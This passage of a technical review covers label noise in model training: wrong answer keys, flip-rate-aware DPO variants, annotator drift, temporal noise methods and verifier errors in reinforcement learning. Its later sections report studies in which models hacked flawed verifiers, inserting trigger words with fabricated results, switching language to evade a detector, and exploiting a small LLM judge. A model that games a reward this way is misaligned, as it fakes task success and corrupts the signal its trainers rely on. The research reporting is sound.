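At moderate rates, these mistakes weren't clearly more harmful than random ones. With half the keys wrong, accuracy on MATH-500 was a little over 3 points below the result for correct keys. In an experiment cited by Gupta and Joshi, reversing the rewards on a random 40% of questions lowered accuracy on the same benchmark from 75.9% to 72.0%. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different models and algorithms.

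The difference is clearer in what correction can do. With half the keys wrong, Zhu and Kang tested five changes to GRPO, the standard training algorithm, including the forward correction from Cai and colleagues. None did noticeably better than plain GRPO. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed even with the true noise rates.

Its formula shows why an accurate average rate doesn't help. If half the keys are wrong, the false-rejection rate is 0.5, so the correction gives accepted answers a weight of 0.5 and rejected ones −0.5. On a question with a wrong key, the model's usual mistake therefore gets 0.5 and the correct answer gets −0.5. Fixing this would require knowing which questions have wrong keys, and anyone who knew that could remove those questions.

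Wrong keys written by people cause similar losses, so the problem isn't limited to artificial data. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and found errors in 372 of them. Across five models, training on the original examples gave accuracy 5% to 12% lower than training on the corrected ones. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the errors' structure from the effect of their 62% rate.

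### Estimating a flip rate for each comparison

Some recent methods replace the single flip rate in preference training with one for each comparison. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, proposed flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO). If u is the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice, and ρ(x) is the estimated flip rate for that comparison, the loss is

−log[(1 − ρ(x)) · u + ρ(x) · (1 − u)].

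Chowdhury and colleagues considered the version of this loss with the same flip rate for every comparison, but rejected it in favour of rDPO. FA-DPO estimates the flip rate ρ(x) from the two responses' lengths, how well the language model predicts their text, and the model's implicit rewards for them. After a warm-up, training alternates between updating the flip rates and updating the language model. The table shows how strongly the loss pushes the model towards the recorded choice, with negative numbers indicating a push towards the other response.

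| Model's current probability for the recorded choice | ρ(x) = 0 | ρ(x) = 0.2 | ρ(x) = 0.5 | ρ(x) = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.00 | −0.14 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.00 | −0.30 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.00 | −0.30 |

FA-DPO keeps the labels of comparisons with a low estimated flip rate, ignores comparisons with a rate of one half, and reverses the labels of those with a higher rate. It can therefore make better use of easy comparisons than rDPO. But the estimates depend on the chosen features, and Luo and colleagues point out that FA-DPO is guaranteed to approach the right answer only if its model of the flip rate is correct.

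FA-DPO's features also can't represent an important bias, annotators' preference for the longer response. The method uses the absolute difference in length between the two responses, so its flip rate stays the same whichever is longer. This can represent annotators who get tired of comparing long texts. FA-DPO also uses the language model's own rewards to estimate where mistakes lie, so if the model has already learned to reward length, those estimates may miss the labels it learned this from.

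Luo and colleagues give each comparison its own reliability weight instead of using features. Training starts from an ordinary DPO model, then lowers the weight of choices that strongly contradict that model and can reverse them completely. With one weight per comparison, almost any set of labels would fit, so the method must assume that most comparisons are reliable. Their proof allows the flips to depend on the content of the comparison but requires the initial model to point in the right direction. Mistakes that a network learns early are the most likely to break that condition.

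In their language-model experiments, flipping 10% to 30% of labels didn't lower this method's win rate, which was higher than that of DPO trained on clean labels. Its lead over the clean-label baseline suggests that part of the gain comes from something other than correcting flipped labels.

Knowing the type of mistake makes the problem easier. In an extra experiment on Walker with distance noise, Li and colleagues let the algorithm use the fact that mistakes were most likely on similar clips. When they also gave it the noise rate, it left out that share of the pairs, choosing the most similar ones, and consistently beat ordinary RIME. Without the rate, leaving out half of all pairs still helped at 30% and 40% noise. They call the assumption strict, since a real team would need to know how its annotators make mistakes before choosing which labels to discard.

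### When ignoring the noise works

Sometimes the best response to item-dependent noise is to train as if the labels were correct. Suppose each item has its own flip rate ρ(x), which is the same for positives and negatives and always below one half. Then

q(x) − ½ = (1 − 2ρ(x)) · (p(x) − ½).

As with symmetric noise, each item's more likely recorded label is then also its more likely true label, so a flexible model with enough data will make the right decisions without knowing any of the rates. The guarantee that Zhu and colleagues proved in *Label Noise* for minimising disagreements with the noisy labels also covers this case.

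That guarantee can still be weak on difficult items. If annotators flip 5% of labels on sharp photographs and 45% on blurred ones, the factor 1 − 2ρ(x) is 0.9 for the sharp ones and 0.1 for the blurred ones. The number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of this factor, so learning to classify the blurred photographs would take about 80 times as many labels as learning to classify the sharp ones.

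A large network can also memorise individual mistakes before it has enough data to average them out. Zhu and colleagues avoided this by taking features from a network trained without labels and fitting only a linear classifier to the noisy labels. This simple method gave the best results then known on the CIFAR-N benchmarks, which suggests that people's mistakes on these images rarely outweigh their correct answers. The features must separate the classes well, because a linear classifier with a convex loss can fail even under random flips.

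Ignoring the noise doesn't work when most labels for an item are wrong. Annotators in the earlier example label 89% of tufted cats as lynxes, the margin teacher is wrong on every pair near the model's boundary, and a wrong answer key rejects the correct answer every time. The only remedy Gupta and Joshi found in the literature for wrong answer keys was to check the answers again.

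## When annotators' error rates change over time

An annotator's mistakes can depend on when she labels as well as on what she is judging. Suppose people compare the same two replies, A and B, in four successive batches, and the share who choose A falls from 90% to 80%, then 70%, then 60%. Three changes could produce this decline.

| What changed | What happened | Correct share for A today |
| --- | --- | --- |
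| Annotators' accuracy | Everyone prefers A throughout, but slips rise from 10% to 40% | 100% |
| The labelling standard | Each batch's instructions gave more weight to brevity, and B is shorter | 60% under the latest instructions, 90% under the original ones |
| The preference | Nobody slips, but people have come to like B more | 60% |

Only a change in the annotator's accuracy is noise around a fixed truth. If the standard or the annotator's preference changed, every label was correct when the annotator gave it, but the old ones are now out of date. Changes in preference look like label noise if a training method ignores the dates of the labels (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024, *Right Now, Wrong Then*).

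Asking the same annotator twice would help distinguish slips from settled opinions, since an annotator who slipped independently 40% of the time would repeat her answer only 52% of the time. To find out whether new instructions or new preferences changed the answers, a team could give today's annotators the original instructions. If 90% of them choose A again, the instructions caused the change.

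### Drift in annotators and in their criteria

In examinations, rater drift is a change in how a marker scores over the marking period. The marker may become harsher or more lenient without becoming careless. Suppose the marks on 1,000 scripts follow a bell curve with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, and the pass mark is 50. A marker who becomes four marks harsher will fail about 116 scripts that she would have passed before. Having her mark them again wouldn't expose the change, because she would still fail them.

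By the original standard, these errors all go in one direction and all fall on scripts worth between 50 and 54 marks, so a symmetric flip rate describes them badly. If the examiners decide that the harsher standard is right, the later marks are correct and some of the earlier passes are wrong.

People who grade language-model responses can also revise their criteria partway through, because they see faults they hadn't thought of. A grader might notice after 200 responses that some of them cite books that don't exist, and start rejecting those. Her first 200 grades then follow a more lenient rule than the rest. She can fix this by rechecking the early responses, but she can't identify which grades to change from an estimate of her average error rate.

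Records of real labels often don't show why an error rate changed. For example, the differences in error rate between CIFAR-10N's batches could come from different workers or from the same workers being more accurate on some days than others.

*A Probabilistic Framework to Learn from Multiple Annotators with Time-Varying Accuracy*, by Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider (2010), describes a way to track changes in annotators' accuracy without knowing the correct labels. Their Bayesian time-series model tracked each annotator's true accuracy quite well. It also predicted the correct labels better than a majority vote of all the annotators, while using only a moderate number of labels.

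Without correct answers, an annotator's accuracy has to be estimated by comparing her labels with other annotators' labels. If one of three annotators starts to disagree with the other two, the most likely explanation is that her accuracy has fallen. But if all three adopt a new standard on the same day, they will agree as often as before and their estimated accuracy won't change. If one of them adopts it a week early, her estimated accuracy will drop for that week.

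### Four batches with the same average

Suppose annotators label four batches of 1,000 items each, and their flip rate rises from 10% to 20%, 30% and 40% as they tire. The average is 25%, so a team sets its filter to remove the 250 labels with the highest losses in each batch. In the next table, we assume the filter ranks every wrong label above every correct one.

| Batch | Wrong labels | Wrong labels removed | Correct labels discarded | Wrong labels left among the 750 kept |
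| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 150 | 0 |
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 50 | 0 |
| 3 | 300 | 250 | 0 | 50 |
| 4 | 400 | 250 | 0 | 150 |

The filter discards 200 correct labels and keeps 200 wrong ones, although it uses the exact average flip rate and never misranks a label. Ranking all 4,000 labels together would solve the problem, because the 1,000 wrong labels would have the 1,000 highest losses. But that isn't possible when the labels arrive during training, as they do in preference-based reinforcement learning.

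In practice, the losses of correct and wrong labels overlap, so pooling the batches does not fully solve the problem. If the overlap is the same in every batch, the odds that a label with a given loss is wrong are six times as high in the last batch as in the first. A single cut-off is therefore too strict for the early labels and too lenient for the late ones.

The same drift affects loss correction less. The noisy posterior in each batch is ρ + (1 − 2ρ)p, and its average over the batches depends only on the average flip rate. Correcting with the average rate of 25% is therefore right on average if every batch contains the same mix of items and the model has no information about when an annotator gave each label.

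Pooling the labels wastes some information. By the (1 − 2ρ)² rule for random flips, 4,000 labels pooled at a 25% flip rate carry about as much information as 1,000 clean ones. Weighting each label by 1 − 2ρ, with ρ set to its own batch's flip rate, makes the first batch count four times as much as the last and raises the equivalent to about 1,200 clean labels.

Using the average flip rate is no longer safe if the mix of items also changes between batches. Suppose the share of truly positive items is 10% in the first batch and rises to 30%, 70% and 90% in the next three. At any given moment, annotators mislabel positives and negatives equally often, but they see most of the positives when they are tired. Over the whole dataset, they therefore mislabel 32% of the positives and only 18% of the negatives. If positives look the same in every batch, and negatives do too, a model that ignores the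 noise will call an item positive only when p is above 0.64.

Drift can also make label noise depend on the item. If the first batch contains only daytime photographs and the last only night-time ones, a network can use the darkness of a photograph to predict how often its label is wrong. For an item that is certainly positive, a correction at 25% would estimate p at 1.3 for daytime photographs and 0.7 for night-time ones. The batch-by-batch filter would leave no errors among the daytime labels and 20% among the night-time ones. It would be impossible to tell from the data whether night-time photographs are harder or the annotators were tired when they saw them. Shuffling the items before annotation prevents this confusion, although the annotators can still tire.

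### A transition matrix for each time step

Nagaraj and colleagues represent the drift directly, with a separate transition matrix Q(t) for each time step. Their data are sequences, such as readings from a motion sensor with a label at each step for whether the wearer is walking. A network reads the sequence up to time t and predicts the probability of each true label. The forward sequence loss applies the forward correction at each step, using that step's matrix, and adds up the results:

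sequence loss = Σₜ loss(recorded label at t, Q(t)ᵀ · prediction at t).

Suppose the network gives "walking" a probability of 90% and the recorded label is "not walking". After accounting for possible flips, the predicted probability of that recorded label is 18% at a step with a 10% flip rate and 42% at a step with a 40% flip rate. The loss pushes the network towards "not walking" about nine times as hard at the more reliable step. Nagaraj and colleagues prove that minimising the expected loss on noisy sequences leads to the same classifier as minimising the ordinary loss on clean ones, if the matrices are correct.

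They also define a backward version, which inverts the matrix at every step. With two classes and symmetric noise at flip rate ρ, the inversion divides by 1 − 2ρ, so the loss grows fivefold at a flip rate of 40% and fiftyfold at 49%. In their experiments, the backward loss did consistently worse than the forward loss, even with the true matrices.

A team rarely knows Q(t), so Nagaraj and colleagues developed TENOR (Temporal Noise Robust objective) to learn it together with the classifier. A second network takes the time t as input and returns an estimate of the matrix Q(t). Many combinations of matrix and classifier fit the same noisy labels, so TENOR uses the matrix with the smallest volume that still fits them.

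With two classes, the volume of a matrix is the Youden index J, which is also the width of the range of noisy posteriors the matrix can produce. If the probability of a positive label at some step ranges from 0.2 to 0.7 across items, the smallest matrix that covers this range has ρ₀ = 0.2 and ρ₁ = 0.3. These rates are correct if some items are certainly positive and others certainly negative. If the clearest positive had a clean posterior of only 0.9, the range would end at 0.65 and TENOR would estimate ρ₁ as 0.35 instead of the true 0.3.

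The method needs several other assumptions:

- The true label at time t depends on the readings up to t and not on later ones.
- Given the true label, errors don't depend on the readings.
- Annotators record each true class correctly more than half the time at every step.
- The flip rates change smoothly, so that neighbouring steps have similar matrices.
- Every sequence has the same noise at the same step.

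The last assumption fits annotators who all start a sequence at the beginning of a shift. It fails if one person labels in the morning and another at midnight, or if one tires faster than the other. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that different annotators may introduce different error patterns.

The VolMinTime version of the method is meant for error rates that don't change smoothly. It estimates each time step's noise matrix separately, so it has much less data for each estimate. In the paper's smallest dataset, the 192 sequences leave about 154 training labels per step.

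*Learning under Temporal Label Noise* (Nagaraj, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) suggests possible causes for different noise curves. Attention that varies over the day would make the error rate rise and fall in a wave, and the rapid improvement in diagnosing COVID-19 early in the pandemic would make it drop steeply. The paper also gives the example of doctors adopting improved clinical guidelines. This is at least in part a change of standard, because a doctor who followed the old guidelines correctly made no mistake by the standard of the time. A time-varying noise matrix can still map old diagnoses to new ones on average, but it can't identify the patients whose diagnosis the new guidelines changed.

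### The true matrices against their average

In the cleanest test of whether time matters, Nagaraj and colleagues gave the forward loss either the true noise matrix for each time step or the average matrix over all steps. On synthetic sequences at several noise levels, the average consistently gave worse results. The gap was larger for what they call mixed noise, in which errors become more common on one class and rarer on the other.

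This differs from the four-batch example, where the average rate was enough, because a network reading a sequence can learn how far along it is and fit the noise of each step separately. Suppose the flip rate for negatives rises from 5% to 45% while the rate for positives falls from 45% to 5%. Both average 25%. At the last step, an item with p = 0.3 has a noisy posterior of 0.60, and correcting with the average matrix gives an estimate of 0.70, on the wrong side of one half. With unlimited data, symmetric drift can't cause such a reversal if the flip rate stays below 50%, which may be why mixed noise widened the gap.

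With the backward loss, using the true noise matrices sometimes gave worse results than using their average over time. This happened under wave-like noise, where the flip rates of both classes peak together and the matrix inverse becomes very large. Averaging removes these peaks.

Nagaraj and colleagues then compared methods that had to estimate the noise. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean test labels for one dataset, in which motion sensors recorded whether people were walking. The average flip rate was 30%. VolMinNet estimates a single matrix for all steps.

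| Pattern of noise | No correction | VolMinNet | VolMinTime | TENOR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | 75.5 | 88.3 | 86.7 | 97.9 |
| Falls exponentially | 70.0 | 81.3 | 79.5 | 96.6 |
| Falls steadily | 72.9 | 81.9 | 81.8 | 94.9 |
| Rises along an S-curve | 74.0 | 81.6 | 83.1 | 98.2 |
| Rises and falls in waves | 76.0 | 86.5 | 85.3 | 98.3 |
| Mixed | 70.6 | 85.1 | 82.4 | 95.8 |

TENOR beat the single-matrix method by 11 to 17 points when the noise changed over time, but it also won by almost 10 points when the noise was constant and a single matrix was correct. Most of its lead therefore seems to come from something other than modelling how the noise changes, perhaps from how it optimises the two networks. VolMinTime, which also lets the matrix vary over time, did better than VolMinNet on only one of the six noise patterns.

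More accurate estimates of the flip rates don't always produce a more accurate classifier. On a dataset of sleep recordings with mixed noise, TENOR estimated the flip rates much more accurately than VolMinNet, but the two methods' classifiers were about equally accurate, at 70.4% and 70.3%.

Nagaraj and colleagues added the errors themselves in all these tests, because they knew of no time-series dataset with both clean and noisy labels. For a test on real mistakes, they used records from the phones and watches of 60 people who had labelled their own activities over 300,000 minutes. They centred the sequences on the moments when people fell asleep or woke up, and TENOR estimated that errors were most common around those moments. This is plausible, since people often misreport when they fell asleep, but there were no correct labels to confirm it. The errors also cluster around a kind of event,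 rather than drifting as an annotator tires. The readings may well show when someone is falling asleep, which would violate TENOR's assumption that errors don't depend on the readings.

Nagaraj's workshop paper *Time Series Under Temporal Label Noise* extends the question to foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on many time series. These models tolerated label noise surprisingly well but lost that tolerance when the noise varied over time.

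### Discounting old preferences

Correcting for annotator errors does not address a change in the preference itself. Son and colleagues handle such a change by giving old comparisons less weight. Their non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO) multiplies each pair's ordinary DPO loss by γ^(T − t − 1), where t is the time of the label, T is the present, and γ is just below 1. With γ = 0.95, a label's weight halves about every 14 steps.

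The discount was tested on Llama-2-7B with simulated preference changes over 100 time steps. In one experiment, one reward model supplied the preferences up to a certain step, and a different one supplied them after that. The discount gives the newer preferences a much larger share of the training signal than their share of the data.

| Last step with the old preferences | Share of labels with the new preferences | Share of total weight at γ = 0.95 |
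| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 50% | 93% |
| 65 | 35% | 84% |
| 80 | 20% | 65% |

If the two reward models disagree on every pair and the switch comes after step 80, 80% of the labels are wrong by current preferences. Ordinary DPO learns the old preferences from such data. Son and colleagues measured accuracy as the share of new pairs on which the trained model favoured the currently preferred response. They found gaps of up to about 20 points between NS-DPO and the methods that ignore time. The methods did about equally well when the reward models disagreed on at most 70% of pairs.

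NS-DPO's advantage was smaller when the changes were gradual. Son and colleagues took survey questions about global issues and shifted the answers in steps from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. NS-DPO scored above 60%, while the methods without a discount scored about 55%. Adding the time step to the prompt, so that the model could learn the trend, made little difference.

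NS-DPO also matched ordinary DPO when nothing had changed. Discounting at 0.95 reduces 10,000 labels spread over 100 steps to the statistical equivalent of about 3,900 equally weighted ones, but that was evidently still enough.

A good discount depends on how much preferences have changed. For a simplified class of models, Son and colleagues prove that NS-DPO's shortfall in reward is at most of order

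d · √B · n^(−1/4),

where d is the number of parameters, n is the number of comparisons and B is an upper limit on the total change over the whole period. Their proof sets γ from B, so it treats B as known. Halving the bound takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times for standard methods when preferences are stable. If preferences keep moving at a steady pace, B grows along with n and the bound gets worse as more data come in.

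In the experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness with a sudden change in preferences, Son and colleagues calculated γ from the step at which the change occurred. Their formula gives 0.76 for a change at step 81 and 0.91 for one at step 51. A real team would rarely know that step, but may not need to know it exactly, because any γ between 0.5 and 0.9 led to similar final accuracy in a small synthetic test, and the experiments with the two reward models used 0.95 throughout.

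The same discount can make the estimate worse if the preference is fixed and the annotators are tiring. In the opening example, counting each batch half as much as the next lowers A's estimated share from 75%, with equal weights, to 67%. That is closer to 60%, the right answer if opinion has moved, but further from 100%, the right answer if everyone still prefers A and the annotators have become careless.

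The next table applies this discount to the four batches of 1,000 labels and gives the number of clean labels they are worth. The bottom row reverses the order of the flip rates, as if the annotators were improving with practice.

| Annotators' accuracy | All batches count equally | Each batch counts half as much as the next | Best possible weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falls (10% to 40% flips) | 1,000 | 320 | 1,200 |
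| Rises (40% to 10% flips) | 1,000 | 1,130 | 1,200 |

Giving older labels less weight is nearly optimal when annotators improve over time, and it doesn't require estimating a flip rate. If annotators tire, it loses two thirds of the data's value, because the newest labels are the worst and get the most weight.

The labelling standard often changes on a specific date, such as the day a team issues new instructions. Earlier labels then need checking only for items that the two sets of instructions treat differently. Smoothly discounting labels by age would leave some weight on outdated labels from the week before the change, and would also reduce the weight of old labels for items the new instructions didn't affect.

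## When training changes the errors the judge makes

In reinforcement learning with a verifier, the model writes the answers that the verifier scores. When training changes those answers, the verifier's error rates can change too, even if its rules stay the same. By contrast, training can't change which labels are wrong in a finished dataset, and annotators get tired or change their standards for reasons unrelated to the model.

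Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and also any wrong answer that opens with a certain phrase. Before training, 20% of the model's answers are correct and 10% of its wrong answers open with the phrase, so the false-acceptance rate ρ₀ is 10%, and wrong but accepted answers make up 8% of the total. Training makes accepted answers more common. If it increases both kinds of accepted answer by the same factor, their ratio stays at 20 to 8 while the rejected answers disappear.

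| Answer | Reward | Share before training | Share after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 1 | 20% | 71% |
| Wrong, with the phrase | 1 | 8% | 29% |
| Wrong, without the phrase | 0 | 72% | 0% |

By the end, every wrong answer opens with the phrase, so ρ₀ has risen from 10% to 100% and the Youden index J has fallen from 0.9 to 0. All answers now get the same reward, so the model has nothing to learn from. If the verifier had accepted a random 10% of wrong answers, correct answers would have kept getting a higher reward on average, and the share of correct answers could have approached 100%.

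Egashira and colleagues draw this distinction between systematic and random errors. They count an error as random only if its probability depends solely on whether the answer is correct.

### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira and colleagues tested how each kind of error affects training by adding one kind at a time to a program that otherwise checks answers perfectly. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 for up to 500 steps, using a variant of GRPO. At each step, the model wrote four answers to each of 64 new questions. The table gives the percentage of 500 separate questions that each model answered correctly on its first attempt.

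| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained model) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Perfect | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing a polite opening word | 64.3 | 54.3 |
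| Accepts any answer containing a programming word | 0.6 | 2.0 |

They call the mildest outcome delay, in which the model learns more slowly but ends up close to the result with a perfect verifier. Random errors and systematic false rejections mostly had this effect. "Delay" understates the harm to OLMo3-7B, which still finished 13.5 points behind when the verifier rejected half its correct answers at random.

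A model can avoid a systematic false rejection by writing its correct answers differently. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer written in English, so it rejected nearly all correct answers at first. The Qwen model switched to Chinese, and the OLMo model got past the language detector by adding repetitive English words. Both then improved at arithmetic. If a verifier rejected every answer on some topic, however, writing the answers differently wouldn't help, and the model couldn't learn that topic.

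Systematic false acceptances made training plateau or collapse. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, its false-acceptance rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned the same reward, and progress stalled.

The two trigger words led to very different results because the models learned the style of answer that goes with each word, instead of just inserting it. With the polite word, the model opened politely and then mostly worked through the sum correctly, but with the programming word it wrote code-like text followed by a made-up result. Each of these code-like answers earned full reward, so the model unlearned the arithmetic it could already do.

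### Why the initial error rate did not predict the outcome

Training with a verifier that accepted half of all wrong answers at random lowered the Qwen model's score by about three points. Training with a verifier that accepted wrong answers only if they contained the programming word destroyed the model's performance, even though that verifier's false-acceptance rate was very low at the start.

Removing some of a verifier's errors can make training worse. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of approximate answers that the verifier accepted, so that it allowed errors on only one side. The new verifier had a lower initial error rate but led to worse results, especially for the OLMo model. Suppose the correct answer is 100. If the verifier accepts anything from 90 to 110, a model that makes small mistakes does best to aim for 100. If it accepts only 100 to 110, aiming for 105 is safer,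 so training teaches the model to overestimate.

Two properties of the rewarded behaviour predicted the outcome better: how often the untrained model already shows it, and its conditional advantage. The conditional advantage measures whether answers showing the behaviour are better or worse than the model's other answers to the same question. A perfect verifier scores a group of answers, each score is standardised within the group as in GRPO, and the conditional advantage is the average standardised score of the answers that show the behaviour. If two of four answers are correct, each correct answer has a standardised score of +1 and each wrong one −1. A phrase that appears in both correct answers and one wrong answer then has a conditional advantage of 0.33, and one that appears only in the wrong answers has −1.

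Egashira and colleagues tested this with about 60 three-word phrases that the OLMo model already used in 5% to 15% of its answers. They trained a separate model for each phrase, with a verifier that accepted any answer containing that phrase. The next table shows four of these runs.

| Type of phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Share of answers correct after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
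| Common in addition steps | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| Repeats part of the instructions | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| Introduces the first addition | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| Announces a check | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The first two phrases were about equally common, but one led to a plateau and the other to a collapse, in which the model repeated its instructions instead of answering. The second and fourth had almost the same conditional advantage, but the model seldom used the fourth, so correct answers earned most of the reward and the phrase died out without doing harm. A rare phrase with a positive conditional advantage can still spread, because the model learns it along with the correct answers in which it tends to appear.

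Before training, a team could estimate both properties from a sample of checked answers, but only for triggers it had already thought of. The phrase experiment also covers only one model and one task.

The results also depended on how often the trigger worked. When the programming word led to acceptance 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models didn't exploit the word at all, and training was only slightly slower than with a perfect verifier. At that rate, a wrong answer containing the word gets an average reward of 0.5, compared with 1 for a correct answer, so J can't fall below 0.5 even if every answer contains the word. The lower reward explains why a model would eventually abandon the word, but not why the models never started exploiting it. At the start, when only about 20% of answers were correct, using the word would have earned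 a higher average reward than answering normally. The word was probably so rare that correct answers became common before the models could learn to exploit it.

The same verifier can also be harmless for one model and ruin the training of another. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, never wrote the programming word, so it learned as if the verifier were perfect. But it collapsed with most of the verifiers that accepted approximate answers, while the two base models only plateaued. It could already get close to the right answer, so those verifiers gave it little extra reward for improving.

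### Random flips and leaky tests

Other studies have found that training with verifiers is surprisingly tolerant of errors. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, each with three tests. The model wrote 16 programs for each problem, and with a fixed probability the researchers reversed every test result for all 16. They made a new random draw each time a problem came up.

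With no flips, the model's average score late in training was 0.890, where 1 means passing every test. With up to 20% of groups flipped, the average stayed within one point of this, and at 30% it was two points lower. These differences are uncertain, since the 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At 40%, the best score during training was about eight points lower than without flips, and at 50% it was 30 points lower.

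Reversing the rewards of a whole group is a mild kind of noise. It reverses the sign of each answer's advantage, so at flip rate ρ the average advantage is 1 − 2ρ times the clean one. If all 16 programs in a group fail all their tests, they still earn the same reward after the flip, so the model learns nothing wrong from them. If each program's reward is instead flipped independently at a rate of 10%, 81% of such groups will contain at least one flip. When exactly one of the 16 is flipped, GRPO gives that wrong program an advantage of almost 4. These mistaken updates point in random directions and tend to cancel out, but they make learning noisier.

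Plesner and colleagues compared four kinds of flip at a rate of 10%. The table gives final scores multiplied by 100.

| What each flip reverses | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No flips | 88.4 | 88.4 |
| All results for the whole group | 88.3 | 89.5 |
| One test's results for the whole group | 88.1 | 86.9 |
| All results for one program | 86.3 | 83.5 |
| One test's result for one program | 85.2 | 86.4 |

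Most of the figures for the last three kinds of flip come from only one or two runs, but for both models, flipping single programs or results did more harm than flipping whole groups. The reward also included a noise-free penalty for answers without a properly marked block of code. Even at a flip rate of 50%, where the test results carry no information on average, the best score rose from 0.49 before training to 0.60. Some of the apparent tolerance to noise may therefore come from the model learning the format.

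*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports similar tolerance in mathematics. According to Gupta and Joshi, reversing the rewards on 40% of questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on the MATH-500 benchmark by only about four points, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. At 30%, J was still 0.4, and the analysis based on J predicts slower learning, not collapse.

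A Qwen model's high score on this benchmark after noisy training doesn't prove that it learned much from the noisy rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe another experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. One proposed explanation is that the Qwen model had seen the benchmark before. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B.

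Tests that accept a wrong program accept it every time it appears, so these errors don't average out. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measured the effect by training Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 Python problems in two groups of runs that differed only in their tests. One group used the original tests, about three per problem. The other used a separate set of about 105 tests per problem, which caught many more mistakes.

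After 400 steps, the runs with the original tests had earned 8.4 points more reward in training. On new problems, scored with the larger set of tests, they were 0.2 points behind (90% interval −0.4 to 0.7). The weaker original tests had inflated the training reward without measurably changing what the model could do.

The model also didn't learn to exploit the weak tests. About 15% of the programs that passed the original tests failed the larger set, and this share hardly changed during training. Zhang found no growth in 800-step runs with two other models either, although a small rise could easily have gone undetected in the runs with one of them. The untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, so the tests were rewarding mistakes the models made before training.

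Weak tests did much less harm than trigger words, possibly because a trigger word works on every question, so the model has a single habit to learn and each success reinforces it. A wrong program that passes three weak tests usually helps with only one problem. An audit of 2,821 programs that passed the weak tests but failed the larger set confirmed real mistakes in about 48%. Many of the others had failed because of defects in the larger set or disagreements over what the problem required.

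The experiment had limited ability to detect harm. Both groups of runs improved by less than three points on new problems, so a loss of 0.7 points would be a sizeable part of the gain. The models were also small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the programs were short. Larger models working on longer programs might find weaknesses that many tests share.

### What the type of error explains

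Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the harm from a verifier's errors depends less on how often they occur than on whether the model can find and reproduce them. This distinction accounts for most of the conflicting results.

| Type of error | Example | What training does to its rate | Usual outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | Reversing rewards by coin toss | Nothing | Delay |
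| Systematic false rejection | Rejecting an unusual format | Lowers it if the model can adapt | Delay |
| False acceptance with a widely usable trigger | Accepting any answer with a certain word | Can raise it to nearly 100% | Plateau or collapse |
| Error confined to particular questions | Weak tests for one problem | Little | Small or gradual loss |

Wrong answer keys made from the model's own mistakes belong in the last row, and they lowered accuracy steadily as their share grew.

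Some results still don't fit. Besides the collapse of Llama-3.1-8B, Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which independent random flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. That study used a fixed amount of training, penalised the model for moving away from its starting point, and left out the usual limit on the size of updates. Restoring the limit recovered about six points. The evidence is also narrow, because 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

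Experiments with language models as judges suggest that triggers don't have to be planted. Plesner and colleagues had language models predict whether each program would pass its tests, and used the predictions as the training reward. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's final score was 0.869, close to the 0.884 it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the reward from the judge kept rising. The model seems to have exploited the smaller judge's errors, but there was only one run per judge, and Plesner and colleagues didn't identify what the model was exploiting.

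Gupta and Joshi describe clearer cases. One judge tended to accept answers that began with a stock phrase for introducing an argument, and after training, 94% of the model's outputs were one such phrase. With another judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

### Judges facing better answers

A judge's error rate can also rise without any trigger, because training changes which mistakes remain. Suppose a judge catches 90% of wrong answers to easy questions and 30% of those to hard ones. If the model starts with 400 wrong answers of each kind, the judge catches 60% of them overall. If training cuts the wrong answers to 20 on easy questions and 300 on hard ones, the judge catches only 34%. Its catch rate on each kind of question is the same as before, and the model hasn't learned to exploit its weaknesses.

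The mistakes of a more capable model may also be harder to spot. *Variation in Verification* (2026), another study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, examined a verifier that had no answer key. The share of wrong answers it rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing the answers became stronger. If it accepted 90% of correct answers throughout, J would fall from 0.58 to 0.07. The verifier also rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of questions, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

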